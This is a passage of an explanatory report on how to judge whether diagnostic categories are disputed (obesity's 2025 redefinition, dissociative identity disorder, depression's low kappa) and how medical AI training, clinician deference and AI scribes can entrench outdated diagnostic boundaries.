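| Gender incongruence | Moved out of the mental disorders | WHO | None by the move alone | The old chapter, wherever the ICD-10 is in use |
| Postpartum psychosis | Proposed new DSM entry | Undecided | One or two per 1,000 births | Cases spread over several diagnoses |

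The table lists revisions that people remember, mostly because they were disputed, so an estimate of the chance of revision based on it would be far too high. Most categories stay unchanged for decades, and the latest annual update of the American codes, as noted earlier, affected about 0.3% of them. The table also over-represents psychiatry, where few diagnoses rest on a laboratory test and disputes over values are harder to avoid.

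A newer boundary is not always better. The American Psychiatric Association took 14 years to drop the diagnoses it had used to replace homosexuality. Thyroid specialists corrected their 2016 criteria after two years, but in the meantime a few tumours that could spread were no longer called cancer. A hospital that relabelled its archive in 2016 would have had to redo part of the work in 2018, including re-examining slides for papillae.

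## Judging whether a category is disputed, and over what

A reviewer who has to approve a model needs to judge which of its categories might be revised next, and why. Asking five questions before training begins helps with this.

1. Do current authorities define the condition differently? Compare the DSM or ICD entry with the guidelines of the main specialist societies in every country where hospitals will use the model.
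2. Do clinicians who apply the same criteria to the same patient agree?
3. Would the dispute survive agreement on all the facts? Ask each side what finding would change its mind.
4. Who gains or loses if the boundary moves?
5. Do the people whom the category describes reject it or demand it?

The easiest first check is to compare official definitions. American and European guidelines, for instance, set different thresholds for hypertension, and sepsis has several rival definitions. But agreement between authorities is weak evidence that a category is undisputed. In 1970 both the DSM and the ICD listed homosexuality as a disorder, although the diagnosis was already in dispute.

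### Measuring whether clinicians agree

Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance in the studies of emergency codes and thyroid tumours, takes only a few steps to calculate. Suppose two clinicians each assess the same 100 patients for depression, with these invented results:

| | B diagnoses depression | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnoses depression | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| A does not | 15 | 55 | 70 |
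| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 70 patients, so the observed agreement is 0.70. If each had handed out 30 diagnoses at random, both would have diagnosed depression in 9% of patients (0.3 × 0.3) and neither would have done so in 49% (0.7 × 0.7), which makes the chance agreement 0.58. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

(0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.29

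An agreement of 70% sounds respectable, but B confirmed only half of A's diagnoses.

The trials that preceded the DSM-5 found almost the same kappa for major depression. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports a value of 0.28 for adults, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.20 to 0.35. The 11 academic centres in the trials randomly assigned each patient to two clinicians, who interviewed the patient on separate occasions, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The investigators used a close relative of Cohen's kappa, which equals Cohen's kappa when both clinicians make the diagnosis equally often, as in the table. The value was much higher for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), at 0.67 (0.59 to 0.75), and for autism spectrum disorder, at 0.69 (0.58 to 0.79). The investigators graded the result for depression "questionable" and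 the other two "very good".

Some results varied greatly between centres. For borderline personality disorder, kappa was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. A hospital buying a model should therefore look for figures from clinics like its own.

*The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* recounts that critics of the DSM-5 singled out the low kappa for depression. But the criteria for depression had not changed since the previous edition. The investigators had expected lower agreement than in the trials for that edition, which used carefully selected patients and highly trained clinicians. The new trials also admitted patients with several conditions at once. One clinician might diagnose such a patient with depression, alcohol use disorder and PTSD, while another might attribute every symptom to PTSD, so they would agree on PTSD but disagree on the other two diagnoses.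 A low kappa suggests that a label depends on who assigned it, but it doesn't establish that anyone disputes the category.

A category can also be disputed when its kappa is high, because kappa measures only how consistently clinicians apply the diagnosis. Autism did well in the DSM-5 field trials, and people still argue about whether to divide it. Psychiatrists in 1968 might have agreed perfectly about which of their patients were gay, but that agreement would not have shown that homosexuality was a mental disorder, as the DSM then classified it.

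### Separating facts from values

To judge whether a dispute would continue if everyone agreed on the facts, a reviewer first has to decide which parts of a diagnosis are factual. Two philosophical accounts of disease help with this, although both have serious problems.

In the 1970s the philosopher Christopher Boorse argued that disease is a purely biological notion. He compared people with a reference class, meaning others of the same species, sex and age group. On his account, a part of the body is diseased when it makes its usual contribution to survival and reproduction less efficiently than is typical for that class. Whether the disease is bad or worth treating is a separate question, so two doctors with opposite values could examine the same kidney and agree on whether it is diseased.

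The main objection is that someone still has to choose the reference class and decide how far below typical is too far. An 80-year-old woman with thin bones may be normal for her age, yet doctors diagnose osteoporosis by comparing her bone density with that of young adults. Statistics can describe bone density in both age groups, but they can't determine which group to compare her with.

Jerome Wakefield, a scholar of social work and psychiatry, proposed in 1992 that a disorder is a "harmful dysfunction". A dysfunction is the failure of some internal mechanism to do what natural selection shaped it to do, and Wakefield treats whether a mechanism has failed as a factual question. Harm depends on the standards of the person's society. A disorder requires both, so grief after a death, however painful, is not a disorder if the mechanisms behind it are working as they evolved to. Even if somebody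 showed that homosexuality involved a dysfunction, it would not be a disorder unless it were also harmful.

Researchers can seldom establish what a mental mechanism evolved to do. They know what a heart is for, but the evolutionary purpose of low mood is largely conjecture, and people may favour whichever guess supports the diagnostic boundary they already prefer.

Neither account can settle a hard case by itself, but a reviewer can use them to ask each side what has stopped working, and who is harmed and by whose standards. If the two sides agree about what has stopped working but still disagree about the diagnosis, more research on the mechanism is unlikely to reconcile them.

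### How a value gets into a cut-off

Values also affect diagnoses through cut-offs, and here simple arithmetic makes them visible. Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a condition with probability *p*. If the doctor acts on the possibility, there is a 1 − *p* chance of a false alarm, whose cost we can call C_FP. If the doctor does nothing, there is a chance *p* of missing a real case, at a cost of C_FN. Acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*) × C_FP is less than *p* × C_FN, which is true whenever *p* is above

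C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2.

If 100 patients each have a 30% chance of having the condition, acting on all of them produces about 70 false alarms, and acting on none produces about 30 misses. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, it is better not to act. If a miss is four times as bad, the 30 misses are as bad as 120 false alarms, so it is better to act, even though the patients and the model's estimates are the same.

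A developer who leaves the cut-off at 0.5, a common default in software, in effect treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The formula also assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate and that there is a fact about who has the condition. For hypertension there is no such fact beyond the reading and the official threshold, so it makes more sense to estimate the probability of a later event, such as a stroke within ten years. A developer who predicts the diagnosis instead adds their own value judgement to that of a committee, which already weighed the same kinds of harm when it set the threshold used to label the data.

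False alarms and missed diagnoses also affect different people. An insurer may pay for the treatment that follows a false alarm, while the patient suffers most of the harm from a missed diagnosis. Specialists and drug companies may gain from a broad definition. These interests don't refute anyone's argument, but they are a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share them.

The people a category describes also have a stake in it, and may oppose the diagnosis or seek it. McGorry, Hickie and colleagues (2025), in *New diagnosis in psychiatry*, observe that people tend to reject some psychiatric diagnoses because of the harm they do and embrace others, notably autism and ADHD, for their perceived benefits. Either reaction is a sign that the category's boundary matters for reasons besides treatment, and a reviewer should find out what those reasons are.

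However, a term can be popular without having clear diagnostic criteria. Autistic activists developed the concept of neurodiversity in the 1990s, and many people now call themselves "neurodivergent". Dolan (2026), in *New psychiatry review finds little consensus on which conditions count as "neurodivergent"*, reports on a review of 134 studies that used such terms for their participants. The studies applied the terms to 24 clinical categories, and nearly 42% gave no definition. People can share an identity without strict rules for membership, but a training label needs such rules because two datasets could otherwise use the same word for quite different groups of patients.

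### Obesity after the 2025 redefinition

Doctors have usually diagnosed obesity in adults whose body mass index (BMI), their weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, is 30 or more. In January 2025 an international commission of 58 experts proposed dividing the condition into clinical and preclinical obesity. *Definition and diagnostic criteria of clinical obesity* (Rubino, Cummings and colleagues, 2025) defines clinical obesity as an illness in which excess fat impairs the organs or limits everyday activities. Preclinical obesity is excess fat without such impairment; it raises the risk of later illness, but the commission does not count it as an illness in itself. The commission lists 18 criteria for clinical obesity in adults, including breathlessness, raised blood pressure and severe knee or hip pain, which count only if excess fat causes them.

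The authorities disagree openly. The commission reported endorsements from 76 organisations, but the Obesity Medicine Association, which represents American doctors who treat obesity, opposed the report, as did the European Association for the Study of Obesity (EASO). *Unpacking adiposity* (Mancini, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) explains that EASO's framework keeps a BMI of 30 as sufficient for the diagnosis and also includes some people with a BMI between 25 and 30, if they have a large waist for their height and at least one medical, functional or psychological problem. Someone with a BMI of 32, excess fat and no impairment therefore has a disease according to EASO, but only a raised risk according to the commission. Some of the commission's support was qualified. The Obesity Society applauded its work, but the society's president restated the view that obesity is a chronic disease.

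If no kappa study has measured how well clinicians agree, a reviewer can estimate their agreement from the results researchers got when they applied the new definition. In *Defining disease or delaying care*, an appraisal of the obesity framework for the Endocrine Society, Muniyappa, Chukir and colleagues (2026) cite two analyses of UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. One classified 33.1% of participants as having obesity, and the other 67.8%. Estimates of clinical obesity also vary. Mancini and colleagues report a prevalence of 9.7% in a US national survey and 39.1% in All of Us, another American dataset, though both the participants and the methods differed.

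Some of this variation probably comes from the criteria. A patient can move from preclinical to clinical obesity because one doctor ordered a sleep study or lung test that another would have skipped. Doctors must also judge whether fat caused a health problem, which is hard for conditions with many causes, such as an irregular heartbeat. Waist measurements can differ too, because the World Health Organization and the US National Institutes of Health recommend measuring at different points. *Application of the Lancet Commission Criteria for the Diagnosis of Obesity* reports that the criteria were complex to apply even to the detailed records of a clinical trial.

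More research could reduce the disagreement. The commission acknowledged that nobody knew how often preclinical obesity becomes clinical, which a good study could measure. But somebody would still have to decide how high a risk must be to count as a disease. Muniyappa and colleagues point out that mildly raised blood pressure increases the risk of cardiovascular events by 38% compared with normal pressure. In All of Us, preclinical obesity increased that risk by 40% compared with people who had neither obesity nor impaired organs. These increases are similar, so the size of the risk can't explain why American guidelines call the first condition stage 1 hypertension while the commission does not regard the second as an illness.

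The commission reasons that doctors should diagnose a disease only once it occurs. Donini, Ballesteros-Pomar and colleagues (2026), in *Obesity is always a clinically relevant chronic disease*, reply that excess fat is itself the disorder, and that doctors treat diabetes and hypertension without waiting for complications. The reply has some force, particularly since the commission accepts raised blood pressure, which often causes no symptoms, as evidence of clinical obesity. But many people with excess fat have no impairment, and calling them all ill would expose some to drugs or surgery they don't need.

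The dispute over type 2 diabetes is partly about how to construct a classification, a question that better data on diabetes would not resolve. The commission left diabetes off its list. Muniyappa and colleagues object that someone with mildly raised blood sugar and abnormal blood fats can qualify as clinically obese, while someone with diabetes and normal blood fats may not. According to Optometry Times (2026), the commission's lead author answered that the definition of one disease should not include another, independent disease.

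In an early survey, only about a third of the commission's members considered obesity a disease, and more than half thought it was one only sometimes. They later agreed unanimously on the definition of clinical obesity, after the organisers revised the wording to maximise agreement. *Lancet "Clinical Obesity" Deep Dive* objects that a vote can't establish what excess fat causes. That is correct, but experts can legitimately vote on where to draw a line once they know what it causes. Rubino and colleagues say they drew theirs "for clinical and policy-related purposes", even though risk can rise continuously with fat mass.

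Much of the argument is about money. The Obesity Medicine Association (2025) warned that American insurers might stop paying to treat people classed as preclinical under the new definition. *Prevalence of Pre‐Clinical Obesity Among US Adults Receiving Medical and Surgical Obesity Treatment* examined treated patients with a BMI of at least 35 and found that nearly a quarter would not meet the criteria for clinical obesity. But many insurers already pay only if a patient has a second disease, and the commission wanted clinical obesity alone to be enough for coverage. Muniyappa and colleagues add that the definition may matter less than the price of the drugs. They calculate that, at current prices, fewer than 1% of eligible, commercially insured adults could receive treatment before spending passed an American affordability benchmark.

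People who live with obesity are divided too. Two of them served on the commission, and in *New obesity definitions move away from BMI and toward health*, the American patient organisation OAC welcomed the change as a way to reduce stigma. The Obesity Medicine Association fears that calling obesity a risk factor would increase stigma by making it look like a personal failing. *New Obesity Definitions* (2026) raises a different concern, that screening would give 75% of the population some obesity status. These are predictions about how people will react, so researchers could test them.

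The boundaries within obesity should therefore be judged separately. Measuring excess fat is fairly uncontroversial in people with a high BMI. In a US national sample, waist or body-fat measurements confirmed excess fat in 98.4% of adults in the obese range by BMI. The line between preclinical and clinical obesity is disputed mainly over how much risk should count as a disease and what the diagnosis is for. The dispute is also partly factual, because nobody knows the rate of progression from preclinical to clinical obesity.

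### When patients' testimony is itself in doubt

Dissociative identity disorder is a diagnosis for people with two or more distinct personality states and recurrent gaps in memory. Both the DSM-5-TR and the ICD-11 list it, so someone who checked only the manuals wouldn't learn how strongly some clinicians doubt it. Supporters regard it as a response to severe trauma, usually in childhood. Sceptics think that suggestive therapy and popular portrayals can produce or shape the symptoms. This is mainly a dispute about causes, which evidence could in principle settle. But much of the evidence is patients' reports of lost hours, other identities and abuse long ago, and sceptics doubt those reports.

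Akinlade (2026), in *Scaling injustice*, argues that clinicians often disbelieve these patients out of prejudice, and that the patients wait an average of 6 to 12 years for the diagnosis. If the diagnosis is correct, that delay is a serious harm. But the figure can't persuade a sceptic, because it measures the time to a diagnosis that the sceptic thinks may be wrong.

Akinlade also suggests better wording for clinical notes. One note says that a patient "claims to have no memory" of an event, and the replacement says that the patient reports amnesia. This is an improvement for both sides because it records the statement without implying that it is false. Another suggestion adds an interpretation that a sceptical colleague might reject. The original note describes a woman who finds herself surrounded by snack wrappers after binge eating, and the replacement adds that her memory gaps suggest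 "a dissociative component".

It is still worth asking patients whether they accept the category, but a reviewer who either treats their answers as decisive or ignores them has assumed that one side of the dispute is right. The reviewer should look for evidence that depends less on either side's assumptions, such as records made before therapy began, accounts from relatives, or structured interviews by assessors who don't know the suspected diagnosis. Until such evidence persuades both sides, the category is disputed on the facts.

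### If all diagnosis involves values

Every diagnosis depends on values. Even a broken leg is a medical problem partly because people want to walk. This procedure can still sort categories, because value judgements differ in how many people dispute them and how many diagnoses depend on them. Almost everybody agrees that a broken leg is bad, and no plausible change in values would change who has one.

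A reviewer can measure this dependence by varying the disputed judgement within the range that informed people defend and counting the patients whose diagnosis changes. The lower American blood-pressure threshold changed the diagnosis of tens of millions of people. In the All of Us analysis that Mancini and colleagues describe, 28.9% of participants had preclinical obesity, so whether they have a disease depends on which side is right about risk. For a model that outputs probabilities, the reviewer can count the patients between 0.2 and 0.5, whose result would change if a miss were judged four times as bad as a false alarm rather than equally bad. The choice between those weightings hardly matters if 5 patients in 1,000 fall in that range, but someone should justify it if 300 do. No natural line separates those numbers, so the reviewer should decide how many is too many before seeing the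 count.

### Three verdicts

A category is **settled** if authorities define it the same way, clinicians apply it consistently, and no plausible change in values would reclassify many patients. A developer can then train on the diagnosis after checking the labels for ordinary errors. The developer should still record which version of the criteria the labels follow and repeat the review when an authority changes them.

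If a category is disputed on factual grounds, as dissociative identity disorder is, a developer should not treat one side's diagnoses as ground truth. The training data should keep the underlying observations, such as test results and patients' own statements, so that someone can relabel the cases later. The developer should also report the model's performance under each serious definition and state what evidence would prompt a new review.

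For a category **disputed on values**, neither more data nor higher accuracy will settle where the boundary should be. Where possible, the model should predict something both sides accept, such as a patient's risk of developing diabetes within ten years. A named person or body should then set the cut-off, publish the reasons for it and be able to change it without retraining the model. If the dispute involves both facts and values, as with preclinical obesity, the developer needs both sets of precautions.

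## How training and use can entrench a boundary

A model can entrench a diagnostic boundary during training, when developers judge its accuracy, when clinicians act on its answers, and when those clinicians' records become the next training set. The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. Arithmetic is enough to show that a model trained on old diagnoses can lag behind a revision of the boundary, and experiments show that doctors often follow wrong suggestions. The evidence on what happens over years of use consists mainly of simulations and arguments.

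### Learning two rules at once

A classifier trained on recorded diagnoses estimates how often clinicians recorded a diagnosis, not how often it was valid. If the diagnostic rule changed partway through the data, the classifier learns an average of the old and new rules, weighted by how many similar patients come from each period.

Take patients with a blood pressure of about 134/84, who have hypertension under the 2017 American guideline but not under the earlier one. Suppose that doctors recorded hypertension in 5% of them before the change and in 85% afterwards. If the training data contain 6,000 such patients from before the change and 2,000 from after it, the model's estimate for the next one is

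0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.25.

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model classifies all these patients as not having hypertension, just as the old rule does, although a quarter of the relevant data follow the new rule. The estimate passes 0.5 only when more than 56% of these records date from after the revision. If the hospital adds 2,000 such records a year and never removes the old ones, reaching that share takes almost four years.

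A developer can avoid this by removing or relabelling the older records, or by including the date as an input so the model can learn each rule separately. Without the date, the model may not simply average the rules, because a new note template or laboratory test may indirectly reveal the period. A model whose inputs include everything in the definition can also rebuild the rule, which makes it easier to test.

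Clinicians' judgement can enter the inputs as well as the labels. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) points out that when a model runs, the record may already contain a test that the doctor ordered because they suspected the patient was getting worse. The model's prediction then partly reflects the doctor's suspicion. If doctors order autism assessments mainly for children who fit the familiar picture of autism, a model trained on those orders learns that picture from both the orders and the diagnostic labels. The paper suggests scoring models only on data from before the first sign of treatment planning, but acknowledges that earlier, undocumented suspicion may still affect the inputs.

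The averaging follows from how training works, so no experiment is needed to establish this mechanism, but only testing can show how far a particular product lags.

### Accuracy mistaken for validation

Van Oosterzee (2024), in *AI and mental health*, argues that a model's high accuracy is not evidence that a DSM diagnosis is a sound category, though developers might take it as such. One of her examples is a model that distinguished the brain scans of people diagnosed with major depression from those of healthy people with 79% to 83% accuracy. That score measures agreement with the psychiatrists who made the diagnoses, so it can't show that the people they diagnosed share one underlying condition.

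A model that detected an underlying condition might score worse than one that reproduced psychiatrists' diagnoses. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients diagnosed by psychiatrists have some biological mechanism, and so do 10 of 100 people they consider healthy. A perfect detector of the mechanism would match the psychiatrists' labels in 150 of the 200 cases, or 75%. A model that matched their labels more closely could reach 83%, and a developer who selects for accuracy would choose it. To recognise the better detector, the developer would need labels based on the mechanism, and researchers don't yet know the mechanisms of most mental disorders. Van Oosterzee concludes that models trained on DSM labels will "further lock in an already rigid healthcare system".

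Her argument against treating accuracy as validation is convincing, but she goes too far in claiming that such a model can never be more valid than the clinicians' judgements it learned from. When clinicians make random mistakes, a model trained on thousands of their diagnoses can average the mistakes out and apply the shared rule more consistently than any one of them. Such mistakes may be common in diagnosing depression, where the kappa in the DSM-5 field trials was only 0.28. But averaging can't correct an error that the clinicians share, such as a badly placed boundary.

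In *Machine learning for psychiatry*, Hedderich and Eickhoff (2020) had already doubted that perfect agreement with clinical labels is desirable, and proposed investigating cases where model and clinician disagree. If a model classifies a healthy volunteer as depressed, they want doctors to check whether the software failed or the volunteer shares traits, life experiences or mild symptoms with the patients. In another of their examples, a classifier trained on many depressed patients who suffered childhood trauma may learn to detect traces of the trauma, and then miss a depressed person who had none. Investigating such errors could reveal that one diagnosis covers several different groups, which would help anyone trying to revise it.

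This is a good answer to the claim that supervised models can only repeat existing categories, if somebody follows up. The doctors would have to collect information beyond the DSM criteria, because a second interview using the same criteria would probably reproduce the label. Developers also have a stronger incentive to eliminate an error than to ask whether the label was wrong. Neither paper presents data on whether anyone has defended a category by citing a model's accuracy, so this route to entrenchment has been argued for but not demonstrated.

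### Retraining on the model's own answers

Once clinicians use a model, some of its answers enter medical records as diagnoses. A developer who retrains the model on those records is training it partly on its own output.

Suppose a committee has narrowed a category, and consider the borderline patients who met the old criteria but mostly don't meet the new ones. Let *r* be the share of them who have the label in the training data, *q* the share whom clinicians would now label without help, and *a* the share of cases in which clinicians accept the model's answer. After one round of use and retraining, the share with the label is

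r(next) = a × r + (1 − a) × q.

If the old records label 80% of these patients and clinicians would now label only 20%, the share changes as follows:

| Answers accepted (*a*) | At the start | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

In this version, feedback delays the revision but cannot stop it. As long as clinicians sometimes overrule the model and their own judgement stays at 20%, the records eventually reach 20%.

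The calculation assumes that clinicians see an answer for every patient and accept positive and negative answers equally often. It also assumes that each round of training uses only the newest records; keeping older ones would slow the change further. The most important assumption is that the model gives the diagnosis to the same share of borderline patients as its training data do. Many products instead turn a probability into a yes or a no. With a cut-off of 0.5 and a starting share of 0.8, the model would give every borderline patient the diagnosis. If clinicians accept half of its answers, the next share is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. That is still above the cut-off, so the retrained model again gives every borderline patient the diagnosis, and the share stays at 0.6 however often the developer retrains. If the other numbers stay the same, the old boundary persists indefinitely whenever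 *a* is above 0.375.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) analyses a more general process, in which each round adds human-labelled and model-labelled examples to all the earlier data. In one experiment, retraining made classifiers both more accurate and more biased, so a rising test score doesn't rule out a harmful loop. But the human labelling rule stays fixed throughout, so the analysis doesn't cover what happens when that rule is revised.

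There is little direct evidence of these feedback loops in medicine. In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* described them as known from predictive policing but "not yet observed in healthcare". *MLHOps* (2023), a guide to running models in hospitals, warns that retraining can amplify errors and produce more false positives. For diagnostic boundaries, the loop has so far only been calculated, not observed.

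A model can also influence which patients get a label at all, as *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) explains. If the model rates a condition as unlikely, the doctor may skip the test that would have detected it. People just outside the old boundary would then be the least likely to get the tests that might show they belong inside it. One remedy is to keep a comparison group whose clinicians don't see the model's advice, but *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that ethical, regulatory and practical objections can limit this.

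### How often clinicians follow wrong suggestions

Experiments in which researchers plant wrong suggestions give a rough estimate of *a*, the share of suggestions that clinicians adopt. Suppose clinicians ignore the rest and would be right in a share *u* of cases on their own. They are then right in *a* + (1 − *a*)*u* of cases when the suggestion is correct and in (1 − *a*)*u* when it is wrong, so the difference in accuracy is *a*.

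*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, which puts *a* at about 0.60. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, which puts *a* at about 0.37, almost exactly the tipping point in the calculation above. These estimates are crude because they treat all the mammograms as equally difficult and the AI was simulated.

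Training physicians in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the three flawed cases account for the whole difference, accuracy on those was about 62%, and *a* was about 0.3.

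*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the categories discussed here. It tested software that underlines sentences in a child's record that match DSM-5 criteria for autism, counts the matches and suggests a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees made the right decision in none of 4 cases and fully trained clinicians in 4 of 6. Ten decisions are far too few to estimate a rate. The software's design is more informative than these results, because underlining draws a reader's attention to whatever the current criteria mention. Several participants asked for the software to also mark features that don't point to autism.

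Doctors also learn to write in the language of the diagnostic criteria without any software. When Leroy and colleagues asked what information participants would pass on to a specialist, 27.7% of the trained clinicians' answers used DSM terms, compared with 8.7% of the trainees'. Any study of whether AI standardises records therefore has to separate the effect of AI from that of medical education.

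An AI's suggestions can also shift measurements. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The AI generally improved their performance, but it also pulled their answers towards its own. This effect was stronger under time pressure and weaker in people with more experience. For a diagnosis with a percentage threshold, such as myeloma, a small shift could determine whether a patient meets the threshold.

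Some clinicians distrust AI, but their distrust may not keep the boundary from becoming entrenched. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* describes an experiment in which 83 psychiatrists rated summaries of clinical notes. They gave lower ratings when they believed an AI had written the summary, whether or not the information was correct. Such distrust might lower *a*, but it doesn't help anyone identify wrong answers.

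Better-targeted warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, half of which were deliberately wrong. Physicians who also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. This method should catch planted errors, but if all three models were trained on the same textbooks, they might agree on an outdated diagnostic boundary and give it a green rating.

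Most of these experiments planted clear errors in cases with a known right answer. An outdated label for a borderline patient looks reasonable, and many doctors would have given it themselves a few years earlier, so doctors may accept it more often than they accept a planted error.

### If clinicians' own judgement shifts

The feedback calculation held clinicians' unaided judgement at 20%. If that judgement instead moves a tenth of the way towards the share in the records each round, then in the version without a cut-off, judgement and records meet at 50% when clinicians accept 90% of the model's answers, and at 30% when they accept half. The records never reach 20%. A developer who asked clinicians to label new cases without the model could no longer recover their original judgement, so the timing of those labels would matter.

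Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, offer some evidence that such a shift is possible. They asked 105 physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive. In fact, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw the outcome after every decision, yet they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50.

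In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. The physicians still rated it at 67.6 and 47.2, and again favoured the group the AI had picked out. Because they treated fewer "less sensitive" patients, they also collected less evidence that could have corrected them.

The false classification had therefore affected what physicians concluded from the evidence as well as what they did. But the disease was invented and the physicians had no other information about the patients, so deferring to the AI may have been sensible. In addition, the task concerned treatment, and nobody tested how the physicians would classify patients after the AI was removed. The experiments therefore don't demonstrate a lasting change in how doctors diagnose, though one is plausible.

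### What AI scribes change in the record

Reinforcement can happen even without a diagnostic model, because AI scribes draft the notes from which coders assign diagnoses. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared about 20,000 annual check-ups in Massachusetts, a quarter with an AI scribe, a quarter with a human scribe, and the rest with neither. Scores on a standard depression questionnaire were almost identical across the groups. The AI-scribed notes described more psychiatric symptoms, but only 9% of those visits received a depression code, compared with 12% of visits with a human scribe and 12% of unscribed visits in the same period.

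That result goes against the expectation that more thorough notes lead to more diagnoses. Part of the gap probably comes from differences between the patients, since 17% of the AI-scribe group had a depression code from the previous two years, compared with about 20% of the others. After adjusting for such differences, the odds of a depression code, an antidepressant prescription or a mental-health referral were still 17% lower in scribed visits than in unscribed ones. The clinicians were not randomly assigned to use scribes, so those who adopted them early may simply practise differently.

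A developer may find that the same questionnaire score comes with different labels depending on who or what wrote the note. The study doesn't show that scribes make patients look more like the textbook description of depression. To show that, researchers would have to compare the recorded symptoms with the criteria, and preferably with a recording of the visit.

AI scribes might also remove doubt from a record. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,811 sections of AI-drafted outpatient notes with the versions that clinicians signed. In the passages they reworded, clinicians added hedging to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all of it from 3,135. When they replaced one hedging term with another, the most common change was from "likely" to "possibly".

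Under the American rule for outpatients, such words can determine the label. If a draft turns "likely depression" into "depression" and the clinician doesn't notice, a symptom code can become a diagnosis code. The edits suggest that clinicians often catch overconfident wording. But in about 90% of sections they changed no hedging terms within reworded text, and the study doesn't show whether those drafts were right or clinicians didn't check them. The study also counted "or" and "if" as hedges, so some edits may have had nothing to do with diagnostic doubt.

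Two studies of scribes and billing don't settle the question either, because they measured how much work a visit involved according to the bill, not which conditions were diagnosed. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco found that physicians who adopted scribes generated 5.8% more billing units a week. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found a shift towards more expensive visit codes at six health systems between 2018 and 2024.

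### Models trained on AI-written records

In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) simulated what could happen if AI-written notes became training data for later models. They trained a language model on real clinical texts, including 216,307 chest X-ray reports, and had it write artificial ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model only on the artificial reports and had it write the next batch. After four such generations, the number of different words in the X-ray reports had fallen from 12,078 to about 200, and masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in the sample.

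Terms that separate the subtypes of glaucoma also became 78.5% less frequent in an experiment with 1,000 patient records from a Beijing hospital. If this happened in real records, a committee that wanted to split or redraw a category would lose the evidence it needed, because atypical patients and fine distinctions disappear from them first.

Giving the model real images did not prevent the decline. He and colleagues trained another system to write reports from 9,781 real chest X-rays, and each generation learned from the previous generation's reports. The share of reports that stated there were no acute findings despite a serious abnormality on the X-ray rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Detection of most abnormalities fell sharply. The paper's figures for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, are inconsistent. In one analysis detection fell to 30%, while in another the model reported the condition in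 95% of images.

The most effective remedy was to keep real reports in the training data. He and colleagues used perplexity, a score on which lower is better, to measure how well a model predicted real clinical text. Perplexity rose from roughly 5 to 211.5 when all the training reports were artificial, but only to 8.2 when a quarter were real and to 6.2 when three quarters were. Adding more artificial reports made perplexity worse. Selecting the artificial reports that most resembled real ones, along with unusual real ones, improved variety somewhat. With a quarter of the data real, this raised the number of different words the model used from 43 to 93, which is still very few. He and colleagues also want hospitals to tag AI-written text in records, but *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) reports no known production use of this measure.

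This simulation is an extreme case because its main experiments used only artificial text after the first generation, whereas real hospitals keep seeing new patients and clinicians edit many drafts. The language models were also small. The GPT-2 version used, from 2019, has 124 million parameters, and the larger model has 8 billion. The perplexity results suggest that even a modest supply of real text prevents much of the damage, though not the loss of variety.

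He et al. argue that human review fails in practice because busy clinicians miss problems in fluent text, but their test doesn't establish this. Two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries and rewrote 57% of the text in the first generation and 88% in the third and fourth, so they evidently noticed the decline when asked to look for problems. The experiments show how a record could lose variety, but none included a change in diagnostic criteria, so they don't measure how long an old boundary would survive.
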